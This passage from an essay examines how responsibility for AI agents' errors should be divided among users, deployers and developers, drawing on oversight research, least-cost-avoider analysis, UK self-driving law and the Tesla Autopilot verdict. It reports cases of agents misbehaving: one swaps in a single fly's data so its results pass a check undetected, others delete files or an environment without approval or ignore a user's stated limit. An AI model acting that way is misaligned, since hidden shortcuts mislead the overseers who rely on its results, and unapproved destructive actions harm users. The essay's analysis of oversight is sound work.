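In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight required. In his view, the policies give a false sense of security, make flawed systems look legitimate, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

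Imperfect checking still catches some errors, as it did when the programmers fixed 39 percent of silent defects. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it, rather than simply remove the human. He was writing about governments, whose decisions people usually cannot escape by choosing another provider. Deployers can still reasonably adopt his requirement for evidence when they use agents, and a seeded test is one way to meet it.

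In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) apply similar criticism to agents. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues on how oversight degrades the overseer, so the two works are not independent. According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time. They found that makers of agents tend to emphasise intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

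The evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers test agents on routine scientific work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated each fly's average and then averaged those results across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the numbers passed the test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

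Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher described an error that can arise because the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, every label can be off by one video frame, but the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

The team also debated how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions. The agent might make unsuitable assumptions if they included too little, but if they included too much, the scientists would have done the difficult thinking themselves and the test would no longer measure the agent's competence. Ordinary users face the same problem, because spelling out every detail takes away much of the benefit of delegating.

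Reading the full record is often impractical. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about US presidents' birthplaces. The log was 7,230 words long, or about half an hour of reading at 240 words a minute.

These examples show that an acceptable result can hide a bad procedure, but not how often it does. The fly example shows that experts can catch such errors when they have time to investigate. An office manager would probably have accepted the result, because the numbers were right and she wouldn't have known what the procedure should be.

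Passi and Singh conclude that developers and deployers should share responsibility for oversight with users. Sharing responsibility can leave nobody responsible, as in the plane-ticket example. They partly address this by asking deployers to name who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, and to give those people time and training. This works less well in a very small firm, where the deployer and the user may be one person who is already overworked.

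### Who could have prevented the error most cheaply?

In the economic analysis of law, the *least-cost avoider* is the party that could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost. The idea owes much to the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If the least-cost avoider has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to take the cheapest precaution. The cost includes the time and knowledge the precaution requires, so a precaution that most people fail to carry out is expensive even if it sounds simple.

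| Error | Cheapest precaution | Who should usually take it |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives a vague target | Name the exact folder | User |
| The agent's clean-up code contains a hidden fault | Test the code on linked folders before releasing the agent | Developer |
| The agent ignores a limit the user stated | Enforce the limit through the harness or the agent's access | Developer or deployer |

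When a request has *a vague target*, the user can often name the folder in ten seconds, and nobody else can know which one they meant without asking. But if the agent finds three matching folders and deletes one without asking, the developer shares the responsibility, because a question would have taken little effort and the developer can build it in for every user at once.

*A hidden technical fault* is different because checking for it takes users much longer. Suppose 100,000 people each spend 15 minutes a month reading their agent's clean-up scripts. At £40 an hour, their time would cost £1 million a month, and most of them would still miss a fault like the one involving junctions. A developer who could fix the fault once for £50,000 would be the least-cost avoider. For faults that nobody has discovered yet, the cheapest precaution may be a backup, which is usually up to the deployer.

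When an agent ignores a stated limit, the user has already taken the easiest precaution. Repeating the rule adds little, so enforcing it is up to the developer or deployer. Summer Yue, who told her agent not to act on her inbox without approval, was both user and deployer, and she knew enough about agents that she could have limited hers to read-only access. A consumer who has never heard of such a setting would have a much better excuse.

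The principle has two weaknesses as a guide to fairness. It tends to pick one party, although modest precautions by two parties may work better than an expensive precaution by one. It can also place a loss on someone who cannot afford it. An employee may be the person who can most easily check a £50,000 payment, but that doesn't mean she should repay the money if she makes an honest mistake. Her employer can require the check and still bear the loss, since it can buy insurance or set money aside.

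### What driving law suggests

Driving is a more developed example of dividing responsibility between a person and an automated system. Under the United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the "user-in-charge" is the person sitting in position to control a car while an authorised self-driving feature drives it. This person is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives, but that protection does not by itself settle who compensates an injured pedestrian.

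The protection has limits. When the car issues a "transition demand", a request to take over, the user-in-charge has a set period to respond, after which they can again be liable for the driving unless the car breaches certain requirements of its authorisation. They also lose protection if they deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't. They remain responsible for things unrelated to how the car drives, such as paying tolls.

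The law firm CMS expects these rules to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027. The marketing restrictions start earlier, on 7 January 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* explains that these restrictions appear intended to distinguish cars that drive themselves from systems that only assist a driver. The distinction matters because a person who wrongly believes the car is driving itself may stop watching the road.

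The most useful idea here for agents is that responsibility returns to the person only after a warning and enough time to act on it. A permission prompt can meet both conditions if it describes the action clearly and waits for an answer, but an alert that appears during a nine-second deletion leaves too little time to act. The comparison does not justify giving all users of agents the same protection, however. The UK protects people in cars that an authority has approved for a defined job, whereas an agent's user can give it almost any job and may cause the harm through a careless instruction.

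The American case *Benavides v. Tesla* involved a system that only assisted the driver. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator until the car reached 62 miles per hour, overriding Autopilot's limit of 45. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

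McGee admitted that he knew he was responsible for driving safely, and that he would have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked. The car had detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not brake.

Tesla also recorded McGee's misuse of Autopilot but did not significantly restrict his use of it. In three months, his car logged 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet it let drivers use Autopilot on country roads like this one.

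In August 2025 a jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Tesla had to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. According to the post, it mattered that the victims were bystanders, because in most states a driver who sued Tesla after being found 67 percent at fault would have received nothing.

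Despite McGee's admission, the judge had ruled before the trial that his unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She also let the claim about inadequate warnings proceed, partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in February 2026 the same judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict and found that the evidence "more than supports" it. Electrek (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that the verdict contradicts basic Florida law. The case then went to a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief against the verdict there on 9 July and lists the case as pending. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports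 that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to cancel the award, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The court does not appear to have ruled, so the verdict is not yet a settled precedent.

The case shows that the least-cost avoider can change over time. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds, McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. But weeks earlier, Tesla could have acted on his repeated strikeouts or blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, says the court thought such limits might have reduced foreseeable misuse. They might not have prevented this crash, though. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee could still have accelerated without Autopilot and might have been just as distracted.

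Agent developers may be in a position like Tesla's, because they also collect records of how people use their products. A developer that knows most testers approved an obviously dangerous command will find it harder to argue that a permission prompt was an adequate safeguard. The developer's knowledge does not excuse a user who understood the command and approved it anyway.

### Conditions for holding a user responsible

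These cases suggest five conditions under which it is fair to hold a user responsible for failing to prevent an agent's error. The conditions are a proposal, and courts do not apply them as a list.

1. **Information.** The user knew, or could easily have found out, what the agent was about to do and why it was risky.
2. **Ability.** People with similar training can usually recognise this kind of error. A job title or a completed course is not enough evidence of that.
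3. **Time.** The user had long enough to understand the problem and act, given everything else they had to do.
4. **Authority.** The user could refuse or stop the action without someone else's permission and without fear of punishment.
5. **A workable alternative.** The user had another realistic way to do the job or could leave it undone. The Financial Times reports that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their use. A target like that can make a formal right to refuse hard to exercise.

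People should not escape responsibility by removing one of its conditions themselves. McGee had no view of the road because he looked down, and a user may lack information because he closed a two-line warning without reading it. But developers can predict that most people won't read a 100-page manual or study their two-hundredth approval prompt of the day. If a safeguard depends on behaviour that almost nobody manages, its failure is mainly the designer's responsibility.

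The table applies the conditions to three invented examples. In the first, an accounts clerk releases 300 payments that an agent prepared, and one goes to the wrong account. In the second, a father asks an agent to organise his photos, and it deletes some without asking. In the third, a solicitor submits an agent's draft to a court without checking it, and two of the cases it cites do not exist.

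| Condition | Clerk | Father | Solicitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Incomplete, because the screen hides account changes | No, nothing warned him about deletion | Yes, invented citations are a well-known problem |
| Ability | Rarely, since a wrong digit looks normal | No, he never saw the deletion coming | Yes, by looking up each case |
| Time | One minute per payment | None | Two days |
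| Authority | No, only her manager can delay a payment | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | No, the firm has abolished manual payments | Yes, he could sort them himself | Yes, she could do the research herself |
| Who is mainly responsible | Employer | Developer | Solicitor |

The clerk's employer could have supplied almost everything she lacked, including an automatic check of the account number against the supplier register. If she had recognised that the number was wrong and released the payment anyway to avoid an argument, she would carry some responsibility, but her employer would still have to explain why she couldn't delay the payment herself.

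The father is not responsible just because he could have sorted the photos himself, since he had no reason to think that organising them might mean deleting them. If the agent had shown him the photos, explained that deletion was permanent and waited for his approval, he would have had the information and time to protect them. Approving without looking would then have been largely his own fault.

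The solicitor meets all five conditions for the invented cases, but she would not meet them for every error the agent makes. If a hidden fault made the agent send her client's file to a stranger, she might have had no way to notice it. Her firm could still owe the client an explanation and compensation, because the client hired the firm and had no say in its choice of software. The firm could then try to recover the money from the developer, since the party that first compensates the victim is not necessarily the one to blame.

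When nobody could reasonably have foreseen an error, someone still has to bear the loss. There is a good case for placing it on the developer or the deployer, whichever can more easily insure against it or spread the cost across many customers. This also gives that company a reason to look for such errors.

Amazon has published too little for anyone to judge the Kiro case by these conditions. If the engineer knew how much access the agent had and left it unattended, the engineer deserves some of the blame, since a weekly usage target does not force anyone to let an agent change a live system unsupervised. If the engineer did not know about the extra access, the condition of information was not met. Either way, Amazon, as the deployer, was responsible for a system in which one engineer and an agent could delete the environment without a second person's approval.
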